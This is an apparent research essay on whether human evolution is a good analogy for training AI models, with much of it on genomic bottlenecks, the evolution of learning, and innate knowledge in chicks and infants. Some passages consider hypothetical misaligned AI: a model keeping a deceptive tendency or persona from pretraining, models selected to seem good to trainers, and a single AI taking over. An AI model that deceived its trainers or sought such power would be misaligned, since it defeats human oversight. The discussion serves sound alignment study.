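Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are an evolutionary success. Measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. If intelligence often turned animals away from reproduction, he would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out. He accepts that we could never have observed our own extinction. He also points out that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so childless people aren't a sign of failure.

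The best objection came from a commenter called TekhneMakre. Selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, even if the species shrinks as a result. Suppose a fraction p of a population carries a selfish gene, and the average number of surviving offspring per parent is:

carriers: 1.1 × (1 − 0.2p)

others: 1 − 0.2p

Carriers of the gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, so it spreads until everyone has it. By then each parent leaves only 0.88 offspring, so the population falls by 12 per cent every generation. Population size is therefore a poor measure of what selection has favoured. Cannell replied that selection between groups and species works against such genes. TekhneMakre thought that kind of selection was far weaker than the selection within a species that had shaped humans.

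TekhneMakre and Cannell continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre noted that few men are eager to donate sperm, although it would be an easy way to spread their genes. TekhneMakre also argued that human population growth doesn't show that people want to spread their genes, because technology is useful for almost any goal and more people survive as a side effect. Cannell answered that only the outcome counts, and that it has been excellent so far.

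TekhneMakre conceded that evolution has no goals for the long-term future, so it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with it. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for a planner that was selected for one thing but pursues another. Premises 1 and 2 still hold in this form, because they concern what people try to do, and Cannell's figures don't bear on that.

Cannell is also less optimistic about a single AI suddenly taking over the world, which he compares to one medieval person doing so by magic. He thinks evolution succeeded with humanity as a whole because a large population averages out many individual failures. With a single AI there would be no such averaging, so he agrees that disaster would be more likely.

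### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, questioned the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. He breeds all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each parent passes on 100 gene copies. The fitness of each variant is the number of copies passed on divided by the number at the start:

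light: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

These numbers measure how strongly he favoured light moths. But he was breeding for colour, so it would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark moths became common in England's polluted cities because birds had trouble seeing them, and light moths returned when the air got cleaner. Sotala concludes that evolution selected humans for many particular traits at different times, so we should ask whether people still have those traits. He thinks they largely do. People have separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and these have always competed with other desires.

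He also does not think contraception broke an old link between sex and having children. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have long limited their families by other means, including infanticide. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 study, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them. If people have remained this close to what evolution selected them for, an AI that developers train consistently towards one goal might stay even closer to that goal.

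A reader objected that the moths' colour didn't change at random. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction were the constant target. The reader agreed that our desires are old, but took this as support for their own view, because the same desires now have different consequences. In reply, Sotala accepted that a trained system may act against its designers' intentions when circumstances change, but rejected the claim that human history gives strong reason to expect the system's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable.

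Soares drew a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hoped everyone could agree that people regularly trade off fitness against other things. His more controversial claim was that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way we care about fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. The contraception argument supports the first claim much better than the second.

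### Which premises each view accepts

People who compare pretraining with evolution accept at least part of premise 3, but they don't have to accept the whole argument. Karpathy thinks the two processes play the same role while rewarding very different things. An optimistic character in Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* adds that developers can supervise training much more densely than evolution could. Evolution only registered which genes spread, whereas pretraining corrects a model on billions of examples. Reinforcement learning then often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model:

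maximize E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the pretrained model and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which becomes very large if the new model often writes things that the pretrained one almost never would. If pretraining has already shaped most of the model's behavior by copying how people think, a little reinforcement learning may steer the result safely. Davis's pessimist replies that training has selected the model for seeming good to its trainers. Our ancestors, too, would have looked as though they were pursuing fitness.

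On the lifetime-learning view, premise 3 is false. Pope and Turner still expect people and models to end up with values that differ from their rewards, but they would study how this happens in people rather than in evolution.

Byrnes's theory suggests a different version of premise 3, in which the programmers who write a reward function take evolution's place. Pope rejects this version too, because programmers choose a training method for very different reasons from those that shaped the brain. Byrnes can reply that the problem is the same in both cases, because whoever designs the rewards has to predict what those rewards will lead a powerful learner to want, possibly in a world the designer has never seen.

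If pretraining has no biological counterpart, premise 3 fails again, but the conclusion may still be true. On the persona selection account, training a model to give honest-sounding answers could select an honest character or a skilled liar, depending on which character the examples fit better.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text full of successful liars, then rewards it for honest answers. If pretraining is like evolution, a tendency to deceive should remain and reappear in situations the rewards didn't cover. If pretraining is like growing up, the order of training should matter a lot, and the model should learn honesty more firmly if it comes first. If rewards matter most, the lies in the text should have little lasting effect as long as the developer catches and penalizes new ones. If training selects a character, a few well-chosen examples could select one that is honest in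 many situations, but a few bad examples could bring back a deceptive one.

The table gives the general predictions. They follow from the comparisons, though supporters of each view may not accept every detail.

| View | Where dispositions are fixed | How reversible they are | Main lever for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining does evolution's job | Mostly in pretraining; in Buckman's version, in any training that changes the weights | Hard to reverse; later training mostly changes how they show | Pretraining data |
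| Pretraining is lifetime learning | Gradually, throughout training, with early experience shaping what comes later | Easy to change at first, harder once values influence further learning | Order of experience |
| Evolution mainly supplied reward functions | Wherever rewards act, which at present is mostly post-training | Reversible if the rewards change and the model keeps learning | Reward design |
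| Pretraining has no counterpart in biology | Pretraining supplies the possible characters, and post-training selects among them | Easy to switch in either direction, but the other characters remain available | Choice of character |

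## How much can be built in, and when building in beats learning

Supporters of the different views disagree partly about how much an animal can inherit. Patel based his objection to the evolution comparison partly on the size of the genome, which he gave as "three gigabytes of DNA". That figure counts each letter of DNA as a byte. DNA has only four letters, so each one carries 2 bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

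Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, which he compares to an hour or so of streaming video.

### Why a genome can't list synapses

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses. A genome that listed them would have to name the neuron at the far end of every synapse, and picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits:

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

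That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each synapse. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only 302 neurons. A table showing which of them connect would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A large brain has to grow by rules. One such rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", describes a grid of any size in a few words. Other rules use molecules on cell surfaces as address labels that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. Development can also repeat one module many times, as some neuroscientists think it does in the cortex. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), a paper from Zador's laboratory, also concludes that brain development must involve some form of compression, because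 the genome is so small compared with the wiring it has to specify.

The genome is therefore too small to list every synapse, but its size doesn't show whether evolution supplies knowledge or only a way of learning, because rules can encode either. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a tenth of it would hold 78 megabytes, as much as a large computer program. Some of that could describe reward functions, which Marblestone suggested to Patel may contain much of the complexity that evolution produced.

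Zador thinks the limit may be useful, because a small genome favours general rules that are more likely to work in new circumstances. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so evolution could have given humans a larger one. The lungfish is weak evidence, though, because very large genomes are mostly repeated sequences.

Language models have much more room than genomes. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times the capacity of the human genome.

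### Passing a network through a small genome

Zador and three colleagues tested how much skill a small set of wiring rules can hold. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used two artificial networks. The larger one, the p-network, performs a task such as recognizing handwritten digits. The smaller one, the g-network, stands in for the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a label, such as a string of ten binary digits, and the g-network turns any two labels into the strength of the connection between those neurons:

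wᵢⱼ = g(labelᵢ, labelⱼ)

Running the g-network on every pair of neurons wires up the whole p-network. The researchers wanted a p-network that worked well before any training of its own, so they looked for a g-network G that made the following quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + γ H(G)

E₀ is the p-network's error before it has learned anything, H measures the size of the g-network, and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error in repeated rounds. In each round they trained the p-network briefly on its task, then trained the g-network to reproduce the improved weights as closely as its small size allowed. The g-network then generated a new p-network for the next round. For handwritten digits they ran 500 rounds.

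The table shows how well the networks classified images they had not seen. A network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs of ten kinds of object | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

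The g-network behind the 94 per cent result had 1,973 parameters, which would take up about 8 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The human genome could hold nearly 100,000 sets of rules that size. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the rules must have captured how the connections were arranged as well as a sensible range of strengths. Compression worked even better on the video game BeamRider, where a p-network generated from rules about 3,500 times smaller than itself played its first few games almost as well as a fully trained one.

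These networks started out ahead, but they didn't learn any faster. On the photographs, a compressed network followed the same learning curve as a random one but started further along it. So the g-network had stored knowledge without improving the ability to learn. This weakens Patel's objection, at least to the extent that it rests on the size of the genome.

Built-in knowledge helped with a new task only when the tasks had enough in common. A network that started with weights trained on the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data, while one that started with random weights needed about 20. Shuvaev and colleagues got the same benefit from a g-network 92 times smaller. When they transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for an exact copy.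 But transferring the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights. A network with built-in knowledge of digits also learned to recognize clothing more slowly than one with none.

One of their experiments involved something closer to a disposition. A simulated cheetah earned rewards for moving forward quickly. With ordinary training, it usually learned to move in strange ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally from the first attempt. The researchers then raised gravity by 50 per cent. Both networks did badly at first, but the compressed one recovered within several hundred attempts, while the other took much longer because it had to unlearn its odd movements.

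This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a small genome favoured real friendship over faked friendship. However, the result comes from a few training runs on one task, and running normally is very different from being a sincere friend.

The method also differs from biology in that what the p-network learns directly changes the g-network, whereas an animal's learning doesn't rewrite its genes. The experiments therefore show that a small genome can hold useful skills, but not that natural selection could find them.

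### When a fixed response beats learning

Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. Members of species X are born with 98 per cent of their adult ability. Those of species Y start at 50 per cent and need a month to catch up. Shuvaev and colleagues offer a simple formula for what such a delay costs:

p(t + 1) = p(t) [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the chance that an animal is still alive on day t, c(t) is how well it performs, and α is how dangerous it is to fail. If α is 0.02 and species Y improves steadily, about 99 per cent of X's young survive the month, compared with about 86 per cent of Y's, so X will replace Y if nothing else differs.

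But an inborn response is useful only while it suits the world the animal is born into. Suppose an animal has to choose at every meal between two foods, one of which is safe. Which food is safe can change from one generation to the next, but not within a lifetime. An inborn preference is correct in a fraction f of generations. A learner chooses correctly a fraction a of the time, averaged over its life, and pays a cost c per meal for the extra brain tissue and effort. If each correct choice is worth one point, the inborn preference earns f on average and learning earns a − c. Evolution should fix the preference when:

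f > a − c

Suppose the preference is correct in eight generations out of ten. A learner guesses for its first ten meals and gets half of them right. After that it chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its cost is 0.05. Over a life of T meals, it earns:

a − c = [5 + 0.95(T − 10)] / T − 0.05 = 0.9 − 4.5/T

An animal that lives for 20 meals gets 0.675 by learning and 0.8 from the inborn preference, so it would do better with the preference. One that lives for 200 meals gets about 0.88 by learning, so it should learn. The two strategies do equally well at 45 meals.

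Learning has drawbacks. *Experimental Evolution and Economics* (Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens, 2015) describes research in which flies that had evolved to learn better were worse at competing with other flies for survival.

The rule overstates the value of inborn responses because it averages over generations. If a whole population inherits the same mistaken preference, one bad generation can nearly wipe the population out. Suppose choosing the wrong food still earns 0.1, so the inborn preference earns 0.82 on average. But population growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, 1^0.8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 0.63. The learner with 20 meals now earns about 0.70 in every generation, so its descendants will eventually outnumber the others.

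The biologist David Stephens published a more careful model in 1991. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarize his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but follow a regular pattern within one. In the simple rule, change between generations lowers f, and regularity within a life raises a. If conditions also change unpredictably during an animal's life, it can't use past meals to predict the next one, and a falls to the level of guessing. An inborn preference can then be the better choice even though it is often wrong.

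Stephens's student Aimee Dunlap tested this on fruit flies in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). Over 30 generations, she varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how constant the best action stayed. The combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn or not to learn.

In another experiment she varied how reliable smells and colours were as guides, in every combination. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever of the two had been reliable for their population.

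Dunlap and Stephens's work on smells and colours, published in 2014, tested how prepared learning evolves. Prepared learning is an evolved readiness to learn some associations much faster than others. Monkeys, for example, readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers. Earlier explanations relied on guesses about an animal's distant past, and Dunlap described these to UMSL (2014), her university's news site, as "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". In the experiment, the researchers controlled the animals' evolutionary history themselves.

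The result also shows that evolution can combine a fixed response with open-ended learning by leaving the response to experience but making some kinds of experience count for more, as a prior does. According to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, Dunlap's laboratory lost these fly populations when it shut down during the pandemic, so follow-up work on them will have to rely on existing data.

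### How learning can guide evolution

Over many generations, something that animals once had to learn can become innate. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Animals that learn a useful skill are more likely to survive and pass on the genes that made it easier to learn. If the skill stays useful, later mutations can build in more of it. This doesn't require animals to pass on what they have learned.

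In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a computer simulation to show how much difference this can make. Each simulated organism had a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene could make its connection present (1), make it absent (0) or leave it to learning (?). Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible arrangements was useful, and one with 19 correct connections was worth no more than one with none.

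Without learning, selection can't favour an organism that is nearly right, because it has no more offspring than one that is completely wrong. Even if a perfect organism turns up by chance, mating will probably break up its combination of genes. In the simulation, evolution alone never solved the problem.

The learners used a very crude method. On each trial an organism set all its ? connections at random, and it stopped if it hit on the good arrangement. Suppose it has k such connections, its other genes are all correct, and it gets 1,000 trials. Its chance of success is:

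1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)¹⁰⁰⁰

With all 20 connections left to learning, the chance of success is about 0.1 per cent. It rises to 3 per cent if genes set five correctly and 62 per cent if they set ten, and success is almost certain if they set 15. Selection can therefore favour partial progress. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) says that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

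The same figures show why evolution may never make every connection innate. An organism with five connections left to learn needs only about 32 trials on average, so it gains little from inheriting those too. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, selection for fixing the last few genes was very weak. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore argue that the simulation showed only that selection easily favours the ability to learn. They also calculated how likely the learned behaviour was to become fully innate and how long that would take. For some settings, learning raised the chance of this happening by several orders of magnitude.

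Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem. If real evolution can usually improve a trait step by step, it doesn't need learning to guide it. They admitted that it is hard to tell which kind of problem is more common in nature.

The Baldwin effect qualifies Pope's point that evolution discards what each animal learns. The content of the learning is still lost, but learning affects which animals survive, and so which genes the next generation inherits. This passes on far less than a developer can by copying a trained network, and the effect takes many generations to accumulate.

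The simulation also depends on its organisms' innate ability to recognize the good arrangement when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can work. They suggest that some traits that are now innate may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. So even where evolution eventually fixes a behaviour, something like a reward may have had to come first.

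### Learning not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied the choice between building a behavior in and learning it, using networks much closer to those used in AI. They trained recurrent networks, whose activity carries information from one moment to the next, over many simulated lifetimes. Training changed the weights between lifetimes but not within them, so during a lifetime a network could adapt only through its activity, much as a language model adapts to its prompt.

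In the simplest task, a network repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. One always paid 0. The other paid a different average amount μ in each lifetime, with random variation from pull to pull:

μ ~ N(−1, σₚ²), reward ~ N(μ, σₗ²)

The spread σₚ measures how much conditions differ between lifetimes. The noise σₗ measures how hard it is to learn the uncertain arm's reward, and the researchers used it as a stand-in for task complexity. The uncertain arm is the better choice in only about 2 per cent of lifetimes when σₚ is 0.5, but in 31 per cent when σₚ is 2.

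An ideal player tries the uncertain arm n times, estimates its average as μ̂, and keeps pulling it only if μ̂ is positive. With T pulls in a lifetime, the best number of trials is:

n* = argmax over n of { −n + E[(T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0)] }

The player loses one point on average with each trial, and the second term is the expected gain from the remaining pulls. Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where exploring raises the expected score and those where the best n is zero. Longer lifetimes moved the boundary so that learning was worthwhile in more cases.

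The trained networks followed the same pattern. Where exploring was worthwhile, they tried the uncertain arm and then settled on the better one. Elsewhere they always chose the safe arm, even in lifetimes when the uncertain arm would have given more reward. Training had given these networks a fixed response, although their design would have allowed them to learn.

Near the boundary between conditions that favor learning and conditions that favor built-in behavior, chance determined whether a network learned to explore. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights under identical conditions, in which learning was slightly better. Some learned to explore, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Two training runs with the same design and tasks can therefore produce one system that adapts and another that doesn't.

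A maze task gave similar results. It had a small reward that was always in the same place, a medium one in any of five places and a large one in any of eleven. Networks trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. The networks did worse when their lifetimes were shorter or longer than in training.

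Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hardwire behaviours that always work, and also those that would take an animal too long to learn, even if a learned version would suit the individual better. This is why the animal in the food example, which gets only 20 meals, is better off not learning. A young zebra has even less time, since it has to keep up with its mother within an hour of birth.

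### Copying weights instead of genes

A developer can copy a trained network exactly, so nothing has to pass through a genome. Even the small share of weights that Upstage carried over to Solar Open 2 would take up about 11 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 15 times the capacity of the human genome.

Pretraining has its own bottleneck, between the text and the weights. The version of Llama 3 that Patel discussed was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, while the model takes up 140 gigabytes. The model can't store all that text word for word, so training favours patterns that recur. But every copy of the model gets the learned patterns in full.

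Copying also changes the calculation behind the simple rule. Each animal has to learn for itself, but a developer can spend C on training and then run N copies, so each copy's share of the cost is C/N, which may be tiny. Skills that would take far too long to learn in a single conversation can therefore go into the weights. Information that differs between users, such as a name or the contents of a private document, still belongs in the context.

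By this reasoning, a developer should try to build honesty in. Honesty is the right policy in nearly every conversation, so f is close to 1. A model would also learn it poorly during deployment, because it often gets no sign of whether a user has noticed a lie, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's organisms could tell when they had succeeded.

Building in more also has risks. Every copy of a model shares the same faults, so if conditions change, the copies may all fail together, as a population might if all its members had the same mistaken taste in food. An exact copy also keeps any odd tricks the original learned, as the uncompressed cheetah did.

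Lange and Sprekeler's networks hardwired a response when conditions varied little between lifetimes. If each document is like a lifetime, pretraining should build in what nearly all documents share, such as grammar. Honesty varies from one writer to the next, so ordinary pretraining should not build it in, and a newly pretrained model should instead infer from the context how honest to be. This is only a prediction about language models, because Lange and Sprekeler's networks were tiny and learned from rewards, but developers can test it because they control the training text. They could give a model a prior toward honesty by making every AI assistant in its training documents honest in every situation, while leaving the human characters as varied as before.

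## What newborn animals know before they learn

The artificial networks that Shuvaev and colleagues generated from compact rules could recognize digits before any learning of their own. To find out what evolution has built into real animals, researchers have to test them before they have any relevant experience. This is nearly impossible with human babies. In most studies of face preference, newborns have already had several hours of visual experience, as Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) note in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. Rats, pigeons and monkeys are hardly easier to test this way, according to *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, because their young need a parent and can learn from watching it.

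A chick can walk on the day it hatches and needs no parent. Researchers can therefore hatch eggs in darkness, put each chick alone in a chamber with screens for walls, and know everything it has ever seen. They call this method controlled rearing.

### What a chick will follow

Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, hatched geese in an incubator. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) recounts that they became attached to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of hatching, which was Lorenz's boots. This attachment is called filial imprinting. The readiness to form it is innate, but the bird has to learn what its mother looks like. Researchers can tell what a chick recognizes from where it stands, because a chick that has imprinted on a shape on a screen keeps going back to it.

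Chicks, however, have visual preferences from the start. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) kept chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made of a few points of light. On first seeing these, the chicks preferred to approach patterns in which the points moved like the torso and limbs of an animal. A walking cat's pattern attracted them as much as a hen's. The researchers suggest that the chick's brain directs it towards anything that moves semi-rigidly, as vertebrates do, and that the chick then learns the details through imprinting.

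Other preferences are similarly crude. Chicks that have never seen a face approach a pattern with two eye-like spots above a mouth-like one, and human newborns follow such patterns better than scrambled ones, according to *Origins of Knowledge*. *When shapes are more than shapes* reviews evidence that inexperienced chicks are also sensitive to simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. But chicks showed no preference for another likely sign of life in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023).

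These preferences fit Turner's argument that genes can build simple sensory detectors but can't easily specify a learned concept. A detector that responds to both cats and hens is good enough if the first animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother.

### Core knowledge and looking times

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke thinks evolution supplied much more than this. According to her core knowledge theory, humans and other animals have a few ancient systems that each represent one part of the world and are either innate or develop very early. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) lists seven in human infants, for objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. The object system includes the expectation that things still exist when they are out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence.

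Jean Piaget concluded that babies lack object permanence until they are eight or nine months old, because younger babies don't search for hidden objects. But a baby might know where a toy is and be unable to organize a search, so Spelke and others measured how long babies look at events. Researchers show an event repeatedly until the baby loses interest, then show a physically possible outcome and a similar but impossible one. Longer looking at the impossible outcome suggests surprise.

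In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed babies a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They then placed a box behind it. The babies looked longer at an impossible event, in which the screen swung all the way through the space where the hidden box should have been, than at a possible one, in which it stopped when it reached the box.

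Critics say that such results may reflect perceptual preferences. The babies might have looked longer at the full swing because it contained more movement than the shorter one, or because they already knew that motion. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman ran a control in which the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, and the results supported their interpretation. Still, looking time is an imprecise measure. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when someone secretly switched an object and when they saw a new one. Only their social looking differed between the two events. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* tested whether the pupils of babies aged nine to ten months showed surprise, and found no clear evidence that they did.

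Other behaviour is harder to explain as a preference for certain sights. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes an experiment in which 11-month-old babies saw an object do something impossible, such as vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another. They then explored that object more than babies who had seen a matched ordinary event, and were more likely to learn something new about it.

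Even a perfect measure of surprise wouldn't show where the expectation came from, since an 11-month-old has watched objects for nearly a year. Babies can also revise their expectations quickly. *The development of support intuitions and object causality in juvenile Eurasian jays* mentions that babies of four and a half months stop treating an impossibly supported object as unusual once they have seen the hidden hand that holds it up. The same problem applies to the experiments on whether babies prefer helpful characters, except perhaps those with newborns.

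### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Controlled rearing removes uncertainty about what an animal has already experienced. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with a single virtual object moving around an empty room. The chicks never saw one thing pass behind another. Then two screens rose from the floor and the object went behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it, hidden, to one side. Seven of the eight chicks still reliably chose the correct screen.

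A second experiment tested whether experience could change this expectation. Eight more chicks watched an object disappear behind one of two screens and reappear, thousands of times in four days. For four chicks it always reappeared from behind the same screen, and for the other four it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. The two patterns were equally predictable. In the test, the object stayed hidden, and all eight chicks waited near the screen where it had vanished.

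A learner that followed Bayes' rule would soon have expected teleportation, unless its prior was extraordinarily strong. Suppose each event was only twice as likely under a teleporting rule as under the ordinary one. After 2,000 events, the evidence would favour teleportation by:

2²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁶⁰² to 1

The chicks behaved as though teleportation had a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Wood and colleagues suspect this is partly because some brain circuits stop changing after a critical period.

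Each group had only four chicks, although each chick completed well over a thousand test trials on average. A chick could also have passed every test by staying near whatever last covered the object, without knowing that the object still existed. But in the first experiment, the chick would not have learned that rule, because nothing had ever covered the object before.

Experience can still alter the expectation. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that moved in visible jumps developed impaired object permanence. The expectation may also depend on a kind of training before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina long before the eyes open, and each wave is a connected patch moving along a continuous path, much as an object does. If neurons strengthen their connections when they fire in close succession, these waves could teach the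 brain to expect continuous motion. Genes would then supply both the learner and its training data, and the chick would hatch already expecting objects to move continuously.

### Prepared learning

Evolution can also influence what an animal learns without giving it any expectation in advance. The classic evidence comes from John Garcia and Robert Koelling's *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966). They gave rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash and a click with each lick, so every rat experienced the taste, light and sound together. They then made some of the rats ill with X-rays or a toxin, gave others electric shocks, and later tested the cues separately. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but drank plain water with the flash and click, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

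The design rules out one cue simply being easier to notice, because each worked well with one consequence and badly with the other. But these rats were not newborns, and they might have learned from earlier meals that illness tends to follow food. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found in *Selective associations in one-day-old rats* that day-old rats also associated taste with illness and texture with shock, which makes this explanation less likely.

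Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory did not fear snakes, so the fear isn't innate. But the monkeys easily learned it from others. In an experiment described in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, six monkeys without the fear watched their parents react to real and toy snakes, and five became afraid too.

In *Selective associations in the observational conditioning of fear in rhesus monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1990) used edited films of frightened monkeys to test whether monkeys would learn any fear by watching others. One group of observers saw a monkey react with fear to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. Another group saw the reactions swapped. The first group became afraid of snakes, but the second became afraid of neither flowers nor snakes. In a further experiment, monkeys learned to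 use the filmed snakes and flowers as signals for food at similar rates, which shows that they could see and remember the flowers but didn't readily connect them with fear.

In the simple learning rule used earlier for the flinch at a spider, every feature had the same step size η. Prepared learning needs a different step size for each pairing of a feature i with a consequence j:

Δwᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ (sⱼ − pⱼ) xᵢ

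Here sⱼ is 1 when the consequence occurs, and pⱼ is the animal's prediction of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 0.5 for taste and illness but 0.01 for light and illness. If researchers paired each cue with illness separately, the connection from taste would reach 0.5 after one pairing, while the one from light would reach about 0.1 after ten. Both connections start at zero, so an animal that has never been ill shows no sign of the difference. The outer optimizer in Bencomo and colleagues' networks similarly adjusted a step size for each weight.

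By Turner's reasoning, genes could set the step size for taste fairly easily, but setting it for snakes is harder. The brain might have a crude detector for long, winding shapes that, when active, makes fear easier to learn. Byrnes's account needs something like this added, since his simple predictor would learn to fear flowers as quickly as snakes.

Experience still determines whether a monkey becomes afraid. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes work by Mineka and Cook in which monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly with a snake learned less fear, or none, when they later saw a frightened monkey. *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* notes that Mineka and Cook called this "immunization".

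Imprinting, taste aversion and fear of snakes suggest that evolution often sets what is easy to learn and leaves the content to experience. This favours Patel's view that evolution mainly supplies a way of learning, though a biased one. The chicks' object permanence is an exception, and a better example of the inherited knowledge Mowshowitz had in mind.

### Networks raised on a chick's view of the world

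Some of what looks innate may be learned very quickly. In an earlier study from Justin Wood's laboratory, chicks spent their first week with one object that they could see from only a narrow range of angles. They could then recognize it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, asked whether a network that started with random weights could learn the same thing from the same input. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around it and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view. Then they trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on the images without labels. The training loss for the image at time t was:

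loss = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/τ) + exp(s(t, t+2)/τ)] / Σ exp(s(t, k)/τ) }

s measures how similarly the network represents two images, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the other images in the batch. The loss falls when the network represents images taken within 300 milliseconds of one another as similar, and other images as different. Since an object looks different from one moment to the next but is usually still the same object, this encourages the network to ignore changes in viewpoint.

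Transformers of all four sizes matched or outperformed the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the others. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images to read out what each network had learned. But a version without labels also scored well above chance.

Pandey and colleagues also question whether a chick's experience is as limited as it seems. If a brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and a chick is awake half the time, it sees about 430,000 images on its first day.

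*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), from the same laboratory, reports that untrained transformers grouped objects by colour. After training on simulated views of a single rotating object, they grouped new objects by shape, as chicks do. They failed to learn this when the researchers restricted where the simulated chick could look or move.

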